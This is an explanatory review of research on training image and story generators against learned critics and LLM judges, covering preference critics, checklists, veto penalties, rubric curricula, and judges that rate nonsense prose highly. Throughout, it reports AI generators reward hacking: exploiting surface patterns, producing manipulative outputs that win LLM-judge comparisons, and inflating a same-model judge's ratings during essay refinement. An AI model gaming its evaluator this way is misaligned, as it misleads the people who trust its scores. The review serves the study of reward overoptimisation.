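HPSv3 helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other, so whether it counts as hacked depends on which benchmark a developer checks. The checklist helped on both. Thirty people also chose among four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and they picked the checklist generator's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Twenty prompts is a small sample, but the result agrees with the benchmarks.

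### Five million votes and a veto

Ban and colleagues combined a preference critic with checklists on a much larger scale. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard, shows people two pictures from unnamed generators and records which one they prefer. Ban and colleagues trained their critic on about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. The critic is Qwen3.6-27B, a large multimodal model, with one added layer that outputs a score. During training, they slightly altered the pictures' brightness, contrast and colour and added noise, so that the critic would rely less on such surface features.

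They used it to train FLUX.2 [dev], an open generator with 32 billion parameters, for 150 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the generator's pictures from before and after this training on 1,000 real user prompts, with each pair shown in both orders.

With the new critic alone, the best version of the generator won 50.7% of the comparisons, which is no improvement. The critic's score kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined. The generator did worst on following the prompt, where its win rate was below half and falling, while its win rate for looks stayed at or above half. Even with five million votes, the earlier problem of losing content in exchange for appearance remained. Ban and colleagues argue that the votes contain little evidence about details such as a missing object.

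They added two checklists. One has about 18 questions per prompt on what the prompt asks for, such as whether the picture includes skulls and whether they are tiny. Its score is the share of questions answered "yes". On its own, it won only 36.6% of comparisons, because the generator washed out detail and dropped the requested style and scenery. Combined with the preference critic, it encouraged extra objects. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

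The second checklist therefore penalises additions that nobody asked for. When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, backgrounds became plain white, so they used it only for the roughly 3,000 of 10,000 training prompts that clearly allowed no additions. They put all three scores on a common scale before adding them with equal weights.

They then examined 205 of the resulting generator's failures and found two recurring faults. It inserted garbled text when the prompt hadn't called for any text, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustrator's. They wrote a detector for each fault. The photorealism detector compares the picture with the untrained generator's picture for the same prompt, because it is hard to judge from one picture alone whether it is too realistic.

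Giving the generator extra points for passing the detectors would create another score to exploit. The detectors instead act as a veto. If $z$ is the preference score relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault that matters for the prompt and 0 otherwise, the score used in training is

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

If a garbled picture has a preference score of 1.5, the score drops to 0, while a score of −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean picture gets no bonus. The table shows the share of comparisons that each version won against the untrained generator, according to two judges.

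| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference critic alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Plus checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Plus penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| Plus detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Plus detectors as extra points (instead of a veto) | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| Average of the generators trained with and without the veto | 66.0% | 57.2% |

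The veto worked far better than extra points, which erased most of the gains from the checklists. That is a reason for caution about critics like ArtifactReward, which also enter training as a reward, although Hong and colleagues saw improvements over the length of their runs. But the veto didn't raise the overall win rate. The difference between 64.2% and 63.5% is well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. With the veto, the generator won more comparisons for clean text and for following the prompt, and fewer for composition.

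Because the two generators failed on different prompts, Ban and colleagues averaged their weights. The averaged model had a win rate of 66.0%. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, its win rate was 60.1%, compared with 56.3% for each of the two generators alone. Averaging two versions from the same run helped less. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences in the table may not replicate.

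The win rate also rose with the number of votes used to train the critic. With the two checklists but no detectors, it was 53.7% for 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000, 61.1% for 500,000 and 64.2% for all of them. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes, and training on more than 50 times as many added 3.5 points.

Ban and colleagues also put the generators on Arena's live leaderboard, where people vote without knowing which generator made which picture. FLUX.2 [dev] rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the two checklists, and the averaged generator reached 1,202. Under the usual rating formula, that total gain of 69 points means people would choose the new generator's picture over the original's about 60% of the time. Each rating has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the gain over the untrained generator is real, but the extra 12 points from the veto and the averaging are uncertain.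 The same recipe without detectors raised Ideogram 4, another open generator, by only 20 points, and it needed an additional score for legible text because the training had damaged the generator's ability to produce it.

These live votes are the best check in any of the five studies, because people cast them and the generator could not train on them. But the researchers work at Arena, and the critic learned from earlier votes on the same site, so the leaderboard rewards the tastes the critic learned, including any that depend on a quick glance at two pictures. Cho-Jui Hsieh also co-wrote the studies by Hong, Kao and Ban, so their shared conclusion that preference critics need a separate check on content and structure does not count as three independent findings. Yang and Ba work in other groups, and their generators failed in similar ways.

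## Story writers trained on learned judges

Story critics, like image critics, can be trained on votes. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, someone posts an idea for a story, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs from these stories. The critic must pick the story in each pair that got more votes.

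### How well critics predict readers

| Critic | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, off the shelf | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, off the shelf | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best off-the-shelf judge | 73% |
| Trained reward model that reasons before choosing | 72% |
| Trained reward model (Llama 8B, Bradley–Terry loss) | 78% |

A small critic trained on the forum's votes beat the best general-purpose judge by about five points, although newer judges may do better. Training a critic to write out its reasoning first, by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, lowered its agreement.

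An upvote shows that a reader of one forum liked a story enough to click. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes also depend on when a story was posted, the author's reputation and social dynamics. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar vote counts. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that a head start couldn't explain its lead. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without that step, a critic reached only 70% accuracy and usually chose the longer story.

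In 50 pairs that the researchers read themselves, the winning stories often had a twist or a clever joke. One winner, limited to 50 words, describes a singer who bows to thunderous applause and then reaches for the shampoo. Many losing stories felt dry or had confusing plots, but grammatical errors rarely decided the result.

The best critic still disagrees with the votes on 22% of pairs. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because a story can win votes for reasons that aren't in its text. Fein and colleagues didn't measure how often a second group of readers would agree with the first, so we can't tell how many of those pairs a better critic could get right.

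Training a writer requires a critic that works on generated stories, and the evidence for that is weaker. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories the critic scored highest and lowest. People chose the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time, a small lead for stories from opposite ends of the ranking. The lead may have been small because the stories were more alike than those on Reddit, or because the crowdworkers had different tastes from Reddit's readers. On five sets of comparisons from other researchers, mostly of edited or AI-written text, the critic's accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth.

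*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on sets of four stories, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing critic, GPT-4o, picked the preferred story 66.3% of the time. Critics were more accurate when the stories differed in fluency than when they differed in creativity or characterisation, and they tended to favour AI-written stories over human ones. A writer trained on such a critic would gain little reward by writing more like a person.

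Xia and colleagues also found that a critic trained to compare human stories with AI stories learned quickly but then performed poorly, because it could tell them apart by surface differences. They instead paired two AI continuations of the same story, one by a model that had seen the human author's continuation and one by a model that hadn't.

### Three writers and their judges

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), whose method is called RLCS, name two obstacles to training story writers this way in *Rewarding Creativity*. LLM judges have superficial biases, and training can end in policy collapse, where the writer exploits surface patterns instead of learning to write better stories. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, and Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL* (RcRL), met related problems with different critics. All three methods, like VARL, compare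 a group of stories written for the same prompt.

| | RLCS | POLARIS | RcRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Qwen, 72B, with extra pretraining on stories | Qwen3.5, 9B | Qwen3, 4B |
| Critic | 32B model trained on screenwriters' choices | Gemini 3 Flash with a rubric | Frozen copy of the untrained writer |
| Training signal | Win or loss against one story from the group | Rubric score with penalties for length and repetition | Share of the other stories it beats |
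| Failure | Unstable training | Scores that become too similar | Score rises but stories stop improving |
| Remedy | Different weights for predictable and unpredictable outputs | A human story in every group | A new criterion every 100 steps |
| Judges of the results | People | People and other models | People and other models |

The RLCS critic learned from more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a verdict on each pair and explained its reasoning, and Li and colleagues kept about 1,400 verdicts that matched the screenwriters' whichever story came first. The critic learned to imitate this reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning on the other pairs and on pairs where several strong models agreed on a verdict.

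The reasoning critic agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Bradley–Terry critic of the same size, which doesn't reason, agreed on 54.1%, barely better than guessing. This is the reverse of the LitBench result. One possible reason is that LitBench had about ten times as many human choices to learn from. The screenwriters also judged continuations of a given plot outline with set characters, which gave the critic more specific requirements to reason about.

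### Rewarding the wrong qualities

Rajendhran and colleagues used a written rubric so they could see and change which qualities the critic rewarded. The rubric adds up to 100 points for six qualities, such as character depth and narrative arc, and subtracts up to 151 for ten faults, such as clichés and incoherence. A bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each cover anything else.

Writers optimised for the positive qualities produced purple prose, so Rajendhran and colleagues added overwrought language to the list of faults. Very short stories also scored too well, because a story with few sentences has few places for a fault. The remedy multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the story's length $n$ and the requested length $n_{\text{target}}$:

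$$\ell(n) = \max\left(0.15,\ \sqrt{n/n_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

A 1,000-word story written for a 4,000-word request keeps half its reward. The length penalty was kept mild because a dominant one often made training unstable.

A critic can also reward good writing that doesn't fully follow the request. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter writing model on a critic that had learned from 200,000 human choices. The model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 6.14 to 7.05, but its score for following complex instructions fell from 74.8% to 68.4%. In one example, a user asks for a slogan of no more than 15 words, and the critic gives a 16-word slogan 9.0 and a 13-word one 8.9.

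They therefore added a second model that checks the constraints, and subtracted enough from every violating output to push it below the group's average. If three outputs score 8, 8 and 3 and one of the 8s breaks a rule, a penalty of 4 reduces that output to 4 and the average to 5, so training discourages that output however well written it is. With this penalty and a filter that discards uninformative groups, the writing score reached 7.93 and the instruction score 79.0%, compared with 7.13 and 73.9% from averaging the two rewards. The penalty acts as a veto, like the one that worked better than extra points for image generators.

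### When the scores stop separating the stories

In group training, as in the early text GANs, the writer learns almost nothing when all its stories score about the same. Motwani and colleagues found that training with a fixed rubric approached this point. The writer's score climbed close to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained writer did not consistently improve. Its stories also repeated more phrases, and a few contained stray words in other languages. Motwani and colleagues report that earlier self-improvement methods stop improving or collapse within 50 to 250 steps.

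A revised training method replaces the score with comparisons. The writer produces eight stories, and a frozen copy of the untrained writer compares every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half. The average therefore can't approach a maximum or show whether the stories are improving, and developers have to check for improvement some other way. Even a group of eight bad stories has a winner, and comparisons don't remove the critic's biases.

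Using the same model as writer and critic works only if the model judges better than it writes. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the untrained writer pick the best of several of its own stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the selected story to a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts and the size of the writer model.

The second part of the remedy is the changing rubric. In a preliminary test, several writers each trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. RcRL therefore adds a criterion every 100 steps, gives it half the weight, and divides the other half equally among the earlier ones. At step 350 there are four criteria, with weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. A story that beats six of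 the other seven on the newest criterion, and two, three and four of them on the others, gets

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac27+\tfrac37+\tfrac47\right)\approx 0.64$$

The last of the 13 criteria enters after step 1,200. The writer was still improving then and won about 75% of comparisons by step 1,300. The table shows how often different versions beat the untrained writer on two benchmarks, both judged by GPT-5.2.

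| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, one score per story | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Fixed rubric, random criteria left out | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Growing rubric, one score per story | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| RcRL with a KL penalty | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Most of the gain comes from the comparisons. Adding the growing rubric to them raised the win rate by 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, and adding it to ordinary scores didn't help. When Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders of the criteria, the win rate on Creative Writing Bench varied from 51.4% to 72.1%, a much larger difference than the growing rubric made. The clearest evidence for the growing rubric is its effect on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the writer's choice of words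 is. RcRL kept 93% of its initial entropy, but without the growing rubric, entropy fell to 83% of its initial value within 300 steps. The KL penalty removed nearly all of the improvement on FictionBench.

Rajendhran and colleagues dealt with similar scores by adding a human story to each group of five generated ones. Its pull on the writer depends on how far its reward $r^*$ is above the average of the writer's own stories:

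$$A^* = \alpha\,\frac{r^*-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five generated stories' rewards, and $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. If the generated stories' rewards average 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a human story with a reward of 0.60 has a pull of 2.0 once $\alpha$ reaches 0.4. That is twice the pull of a generated story one standard deviation above the mean. If the standard deviation falls to 0.025, the human story's pull doubles to 4.0. The human story therefore has the most influence when the generated stories' rewards are closest together and give the writer the least guidance.

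Li and colleagues compared each story with another chosen at random from its group, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1. They then weighted the scores by whether the output was predictable, meaning its entropy was below the median. They define the weights for right and wrong answers, and for a story a win presumably counts as right.

| Output | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward minus the average |
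|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, wins | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Unpredictable, wins | 1 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| Unpredictable, loses | −1 | 1.0 | −0.875 |
| Predictable, loses | −1 | 1.5 | −1.375 |

In this group of four, training reinforces the unpredictable winner 2.6 times as strongly as the predictable one, so the writer settles more slowly on whatever already wins. Without the weights, rewards varied more during training and were occasionally unstable. That is milder than the policy collapse Li and colleagues set out to prevent, and they don't show a run that collapsed.

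### What readers thought

It matters who judges the final stories, because a generator in Liu and colleagues' study won about 90% of an LLM judge's creative-writing comparisons by producing manipulative outputs. People judged the stories in all three of these projects, but mostly to compare the trained writing model with the untrained one.

RLCS has the strongest human evidence. Annotators compared stories for 300 new prompts and preferred the trained writer to the model before training 72.4% of the time, with 10.1% ties, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time, with 15.5% ties. In human tests of the remedies, the full method won 58.9% of comparisons with a version that lacked the weights and 62.7% with one that used the Bradley–Terry critic.

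For RcRL, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained writer's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so the preference was fairly consistent. But they compared the RcRL writer only with the untrained one, so the evidence that RcRL beats training on a fixed rubric comes from model judges. Those judgments were also sometimes inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the RcRL writer's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the untrained writer's (40.0 against 40.8).

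Two annotators rated the POLARIS writer without knowing which model had written each text. Counting ties as half a win, it won 67.5% of comparisons with its untrained version and 51.2% with Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size. The margin of error was at least about 10 points. Although training had penalised overwrought prose, the annotators still complained of heavy, jargon-filled language, as well as details that contradicted each other.

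An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, favoured the POLARIS writer more strongly than human readers did. It compared stories from 15 sources, and its ratings imply that the POLARIS writer would beat the larger Qwen model 68% of the time and its own untrained version 87% of the time. The human study used different prompts, and counting ties as half a win pulls its figures towards 50%. The gap is still a warning, because Gemini 3 Flash was also the critic in training. Rajendhran and colleagues take the fact that it ranked its own stories below the POLARIS writer's as evidence against self-preference, but we would also expect that ranking if the writer had learned to satisfy this particular judge.

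A different judge, GPT-5.4, scored the longer stories. No training story was longer than 4,000 words, but some test prompts asked for up to 12,000. These are the average rubric scores, which can be negative.

| Writer | All lengths | Requests for 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| Trained on the critic's scores | 49.7 | 37.7 |
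| The same, with a human story in each group (POLARIS) | 52.1 | 44.1 |
| Human authors | 68.7 | 71.4 |

Fine-tuning on human stories alone made the writer much worse, and its stories ran far past the requested length. Training on the critic produced most of the gain, while the human stories added 2.4 points overall and 6.4 at the longest lengths. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller difference could be chance.

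The lengths in the test are requested lengths, and the POLARIS writer produced about 72% of the words requested in the longest group. At that rate, a 12,000-word request would produce about 8,600 words, a little over twice the length of the longest training story. The untrained writer came closer to the requested length, but the quality of its stories collapsed. The human annotators rated texts from other benchmarks, so the claim that quality holds up at these lengths depends on the LLM judge's scores.

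### Fewer kinds of story

A writer can lose variety even when each of its stories is good. A critic that scores one story at a time can't detect this, just as a discriminator that scores single images can't. In the VARL experiment, for example, a writer trained only to win an LLM judge's approval made more than half its stories ominous.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models at several stages of post-training. Quality and diversity conflicted most in creative writing. One model, trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for creative writing, kept almost all its original diversity but won only about half of the quality comparisons. Different versions lost diversity at different stages, including stages that involved no critic, so a learned critic is only one possible cause.

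Preference data can introduce specific habits. According to *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the names, settings and professions that recur in AI stories to preference-training data rather than pretraining text. The paper also cites researchers who blame annotators' consistent preference for familiar text.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines the emotional arcs of stories, such as a fall followed by a recovery, and their types of opening. Ordinary diversity measures miss both patterns. Both became less varied even when the model trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually evaluate those methods by comparing words or numerical representations of the text, but two stories can differ greatly in both while following the same arc. The paper tentatively attributes the loss of variety to implicit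 preferences in the preference data, which the model exploits and training then amplifies.

The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty shows how strong this amplification can be. Suppose a writer opens half its stories with dialogue and half with description, and 55% of readers prefer dialogue when everything else is equal. A perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry critic gives dialogue an advantage of $\log(0.55/0.45)\approx 0.2$. The trained writer's share of stories that open with dialogue is then

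$$\frac{e^{0.2/\beta}}{1+e^{0.2/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ the share is 88%, and with $\beta=0.05$ it is 98%. Almost half the readers would have preferred a description, but they rarely get one. The critic's scores are accurate in this example, so better preference data wouldn't prevent the loss.

This also limits what the entropy results for RcRL can show. A writer can vary how it phrases a scene while always putting that scene in the same place. Motwani and colleagues didn't report how the arcs or openings of their stories changed.

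### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that trained Qwen3-8B to write jokes, using GPT-4.1's scores as the reward. The experimenter changed the judge's instructions whenever the results were disappointing.

| Instructions to the judge | What the writer learned to produce |
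|---|---|
| Rate how funny the joke is from 1 to 5 | Well-known jokes, repeated endlessly |
| Score humour and originality with a detailed rubric | Absurd scenes, often with a "bonus joke" added at the end |
| Score humour only, but consider originality | High scorers that included jokes about the devil scamming people, such as a timeshare in hell |
| The same, restarted from an earlier version of the writer | A long, absurd story about a cat |

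Each change to the scoring stopped one habit but led to another. When the judge scored only humour, it rewarded safe material, so the writer recited classic jokes. When it also scored originality, the classics no longer scored well, but strange jokes easily passed as original. One joke got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality after the writer added a bonus joke involving a tiny alien spaceship. Scores rose steadily in both later experiments, but the experimenter didn't find the winning jokes funny.

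The final winning joke starts with a cat and a laser pointer. The cat speaks and gets fired, and the joke then moves on to wizardry, a portal to a realm of snacks, mice forming a union and an accidental LinkedIn message. Nobody had asked the model for absurd or profound jokes, and the experimenter concluded that it had learned to write what GPT-4.1 scores highly. That conclusion rests on one person's opinion of a handful of jokes. The post reports no ratings from a reader panel, though several commenters were also unimpressed.

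Readers then tried other instructions on the finished joke. One reader got a score of 6 out of 10 from Claude 3.7, which struggled to explain why the joke was funny. When the reader told Claude to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest, it gave the joke 3 and correctly described it as disjointed. Another reader who tried this got the same criticism but a score of 7. An instruction can therefore lead a judge to point out a fault without lowering its score, and training uses only the score.

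Changing the task had a clearer effect. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, another LessWrong post, describes a partial reproduction that gave the writer model a topic and a 280-character limit. The reward multiplied a relevance score by a humour score, and the jokes looked quite different from the originals.

One commenter instead required everything before the joke's last sentence to be setup. OpenAI's o4-mini followed the rule and wrote about someone who analyses wheat proteins and traces the pedigrees of heirloom grains, then realises they were looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The commenter couldn't work out what the joke meant, but GPT-4o and Claude both rated it funnier than the all-time top joke on Reddit's r/CleanJokes.

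## Language-model judges that rate nonsense prose highly

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, looked for weaknesses in language-model judges by rewriting a plain text until it made almost no sense and asking OpenAI's models to rate each version. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP story in The Star from March 2026.

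### From a rainy street to nonsense

Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man who walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from set categories, such as references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated the sentences out of 10 for literary quality, and he repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions, which began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", also got a high rating.

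Changing the text in steps makes the results easier to interpret. A careful reader might well prefer the second or third version to the first, because a little atmosphere improves three flat sentences, but their ratings should fall once the sentences stop making sense. If a judge's ratings stay high past that point, it is probably responding to the vocabulary. This resembles an overoptimisation curve, except that a person, rather than a generator, is pushing the text towards what the judge rates highly.

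The effect persisted when Heilig switched on the models' reasoning features. Nonsense also affected more than literary ratings. When he added it to an argument, a model's evaluation of that argument could go up or down.

Heilig's work had not been peer-reviewed when AFP reported it. The Star's report omits the scores and the number of repetitions, so it supports the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size. The models all came from one company and ranged from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time.

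After Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The phrases were public by then, so they might also have reached later models through ordinary training data. Either way, a low rating for an old phrase no longer shows that a model has lost the underlying bias, so a fair test needs new phrases built from the same kinds of words.

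### Judges that choose scrambled stories

In Heilig's versions, the vocabulary gets more elaborate as the meaning disappears. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) includes a check that keeps the vocabulary fixed, in which a judge compares a story with a copy that has the same words in shuffled order and picks the one it rates more creative.

The paper ran this check on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at several stages of post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Before this training, the base models usually chose the intact story, but afterwards the check stopped working. The Zephyr judge fine-tuned on example answers favoured unusual text whether or not it was a story. The other four trained judges mostly favoured whichever story appeared in a particular slot, and Zephyr's preference-trained version still chose the scrambled text 60% of the time.

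| When asked for the more "creative" story | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model chooses the intact story over its shuffled copy | 95% | 88% |
| Spread of the judge's picks, base model | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Spread of the judge's picks, final model | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Effect of swapping the two stories' positions, base model | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Effect of swapping the two stories' positions, final model | 0.37 | 0.21 |

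The lower four rows come from ordinary pairs of stories. The final models gave more varied verdicts than the base models on the same pairs, but those verdicts also depended more on the order of the stories.

The word "creative" seems to be responsible for the high ratings. The two judges fine-tuned on example answers did better when the question asked for the "better" story, and correcting a grammatical slip in that question did not change the result. A judge that takes "creative" to mean "unusual" will rate scrambled text highly because it is so unusual. Asking for "literary quality", as Heilig did, may have a similar effect, but he would need to vary the wording to find out.

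If a judge favours one position, developers can average its verdicts over both orders, which leaves something close to a tie. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for the unusual, so a judge with that preference gives the writer a consistent reason to produce nonsense during training. Both model families are much weaker than GPT-5, so the result shows that post-training can spoil a judge in this way, but doesn't show that it spoiled OpenAI's.

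A more structured procedure produced a more conventional ranking. *SAGE* (2026) scores fiction on several layers of interpretation, including how well it represents emotion.

| Source of the stories | Overall score | Emotional representation |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical literature | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| Pulp fiction | 3.85 | 4.04 |
| Language models | 2.83 | 3.36 |

Canonical stories scored between 1.7 and 2.7 standard deviations above the machine-written ones, depending on the layer. The gap between canonical and pulp fiction was not statistically significant, so the method mainly separated human-written from machine-written fiction. Li and colleagues found the opposite with academic papers, where judges usually chose a model's section over the expert's.

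In an earlier *SAGE* (2026) paper, the judge checks its initial assessment in several rounds before settling on a score. It looks for signs that it has projected its own ideas onto the text, and checks that it has kept the layers apart and has enough evidence. GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the models Heilig tested, did all the judging, and its ratings agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This agreement shows only that the model is consistent, which it would also be if it overrated the same nonsense every time.

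*SAGE* doesn't contradict Heilig, because nobody had altered the machine-written stories to appeal to the judge, and a model may recognise canonical works or absorb their reputation from its training data. Running Heilig's versions through the same rounds of checking would show whether those rounds protect a judge from his kind of nonsense.

### Whether judges shaped GPT-5's prose

Heilig's experiments tested how language models rate nonsense. In August 2025, he also observed that GPT-5's literary prose contained similar nonsense, and he proposed that OpenAI had optimised the model to produce text that other language models rate highly.

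The observation about GPT-5's prose is based on reading samples. An easy, stricter test would be to ask readers to mark the sentences they can't make sense of in stories by GPT-5, older models and people, without telling them who wrote each story.

Training on a model's scores can produce this kind of result. It happened to the joke writer trained on GPT-4.1's ratings, and Liu and colleagues' generators learned to manipulate judges that reason. But neither case shows what happened at OpenAI, so the proposed cause is still a hypothesis.

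A shared cause could also explain why models rate highly the kind of prose they write. If a model learned from its pretraining text that words like "eschaton" and "void" belong to serious literature, it would use them when asked for literary prose and give credit for them when asked to judge it. This could happen even if no judge was used to train the writer. Human raters could also have rewarded ornate prose during training.

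*Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training made the studied models' writing more predictable but barely shifted their preferences as judges towards predictable writing. A change in how a model writes therefore need not come from a matching preference in judges.

The table lists tests that could separate the hypothesis from these alternatives.

| Test | Expected if model judges caused the habit | Expected if something else did |
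|---|---|---|
| Compare GPT-5's prose before and after it trained on model judges' scores | Nonsense becomes more common during that stage | Nonsense was already common, or appears at another stage |
| Train two copies of one model, one on a model judge and one on human ratings | Only the copy trained on the judge develops the habit | Both copies develop it, or neither does |
| Train a copy on a judge that reliably rejects nonsense | The habit weakens | The habit stays about the same |

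The first test would be the most direct, but only OpenAI has the intermediate versions and knows which of them were trained with model judges. Outsiders can run the other two tests on open models. Those would show whether the mechanism produces this habit, but not whether it did so in GPT-5.

Heilig also warns that companies increasingly use models to judge one another during development, so a bias toward nonsense could pass from one version to the next. The effect appears in every generation from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which fits that concern, but heavily overlapping training data could also explain it.

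### Rising scores without any training

A generator can exploit a judge even without being trained on its ratings. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan and colleagues (2024) had a language model edit essays over several rounds. In each round, a judge built from the same model rated the draft and commented on it, and the editor revised the draft to get a higher rating. The judge's ratings rose while people's ratings stayed flat or declined.

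Neither model's weights changed. The ratings and comments in the editor's prompt steered each new draft, as training would steer a generator. An essay also has only so many faults to fix. If it has four, each worth half a point, and the editor fixes one per round, the essay gains two points after four rounds. Any further rise in the rating has to come from something else, such as a flourish that the judge overrates.

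Using one model as both editor and judge makes this more likely. The editor tends to write the kind of sentence that the judge rates highly, and the judge is unlikely to mark down a fault that the model can't detect in either role. Pan and colleagues found that the severity of the problem depended on the size of the model and on whether the editor and the judge shared the same context. A judge that can read the earlier exchange may reward a draft for following its comments, even if the comments were bad.

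The essay experiment is from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. In Motwani and colleagues' study, the untrained writer could pick out which of its own stories GPT-5.2 judged to be better, but only the essay experiment compared its judge with people.

### Readers' own blind spots

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, took no part in Heilig's research. He agreed that nonsense can short-circuit a model's judgement, but told AFP that he wasn't sure people are very different from models in this respect, because almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots.

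Readers sometimes prefer machine-written work when they don't know its source. *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations*, an essay on AI prose, describes a study in which people compared poems by famous writers with ChatGPT's imitations. They judged the imitations to be human-written more often than the originals, and rated them higher for rhythm and beauty.

A study of stories found a similar result. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg, psychologists at Villanova University, had 1,682 Americans each read one of six stories of about 1,000 words, according to Politis' *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής*. People had written and published three of the stories, and GPT-4 wrote the other three using the themes and some of the narrative elements of the human ones. Readers rated GPT-4's stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. With only three pairs, though, the result may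 depend on which stories the researchers chose.

Many readers may now prefer AI stories because they are usually clearer and less complex than human literature, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Menschen mögen KI-Geschichten lieber*. The article appears to describe the same research but counts about 2,500 adults. The imitation poems were also simple, with easier words than the originals and mostly rhymed four-line stanzas in regular metre.

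If so, readers and Heilig's judges err in opposite directions, because the readers gave extra credit to text that was easy to follow and the judges gave it to text that nobody could follow. A writer trained on these readers' ratings would probably drift towards simple, tidy stories, and one trained on the judges' ratings towards obscure ones. Shevlin is right that both have blind spots, but a human preference for clear stories is weak evidence that people would also rate the corpus and the cryptographic hash highly. Having people rate Heilig's versions under the same instructions would test this directly.

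Certain readers might do badly on that test. *The Easy Promise of Hidden Revelations* draws on B. R. Myers's 2001 essay "A Reader's Manifesto", which argued that much prestigious prose impresses people only when they read it quickly. Recent disputes over literary prizes also suggest this. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* reports that Pangram, a tool for detecting AI text, classified the winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the latest Caine Prize as AI-written.

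Nobody has established this in either case, but if it is correct, human juries rewarded machine prose full of strained imagery. The Caine Prize winner's agency says the work is his own, and the organisers are investigating. The Commonwealth committee called its judging process robust. Pangram is itself a learned classifier, so its result is evidence but not proof.

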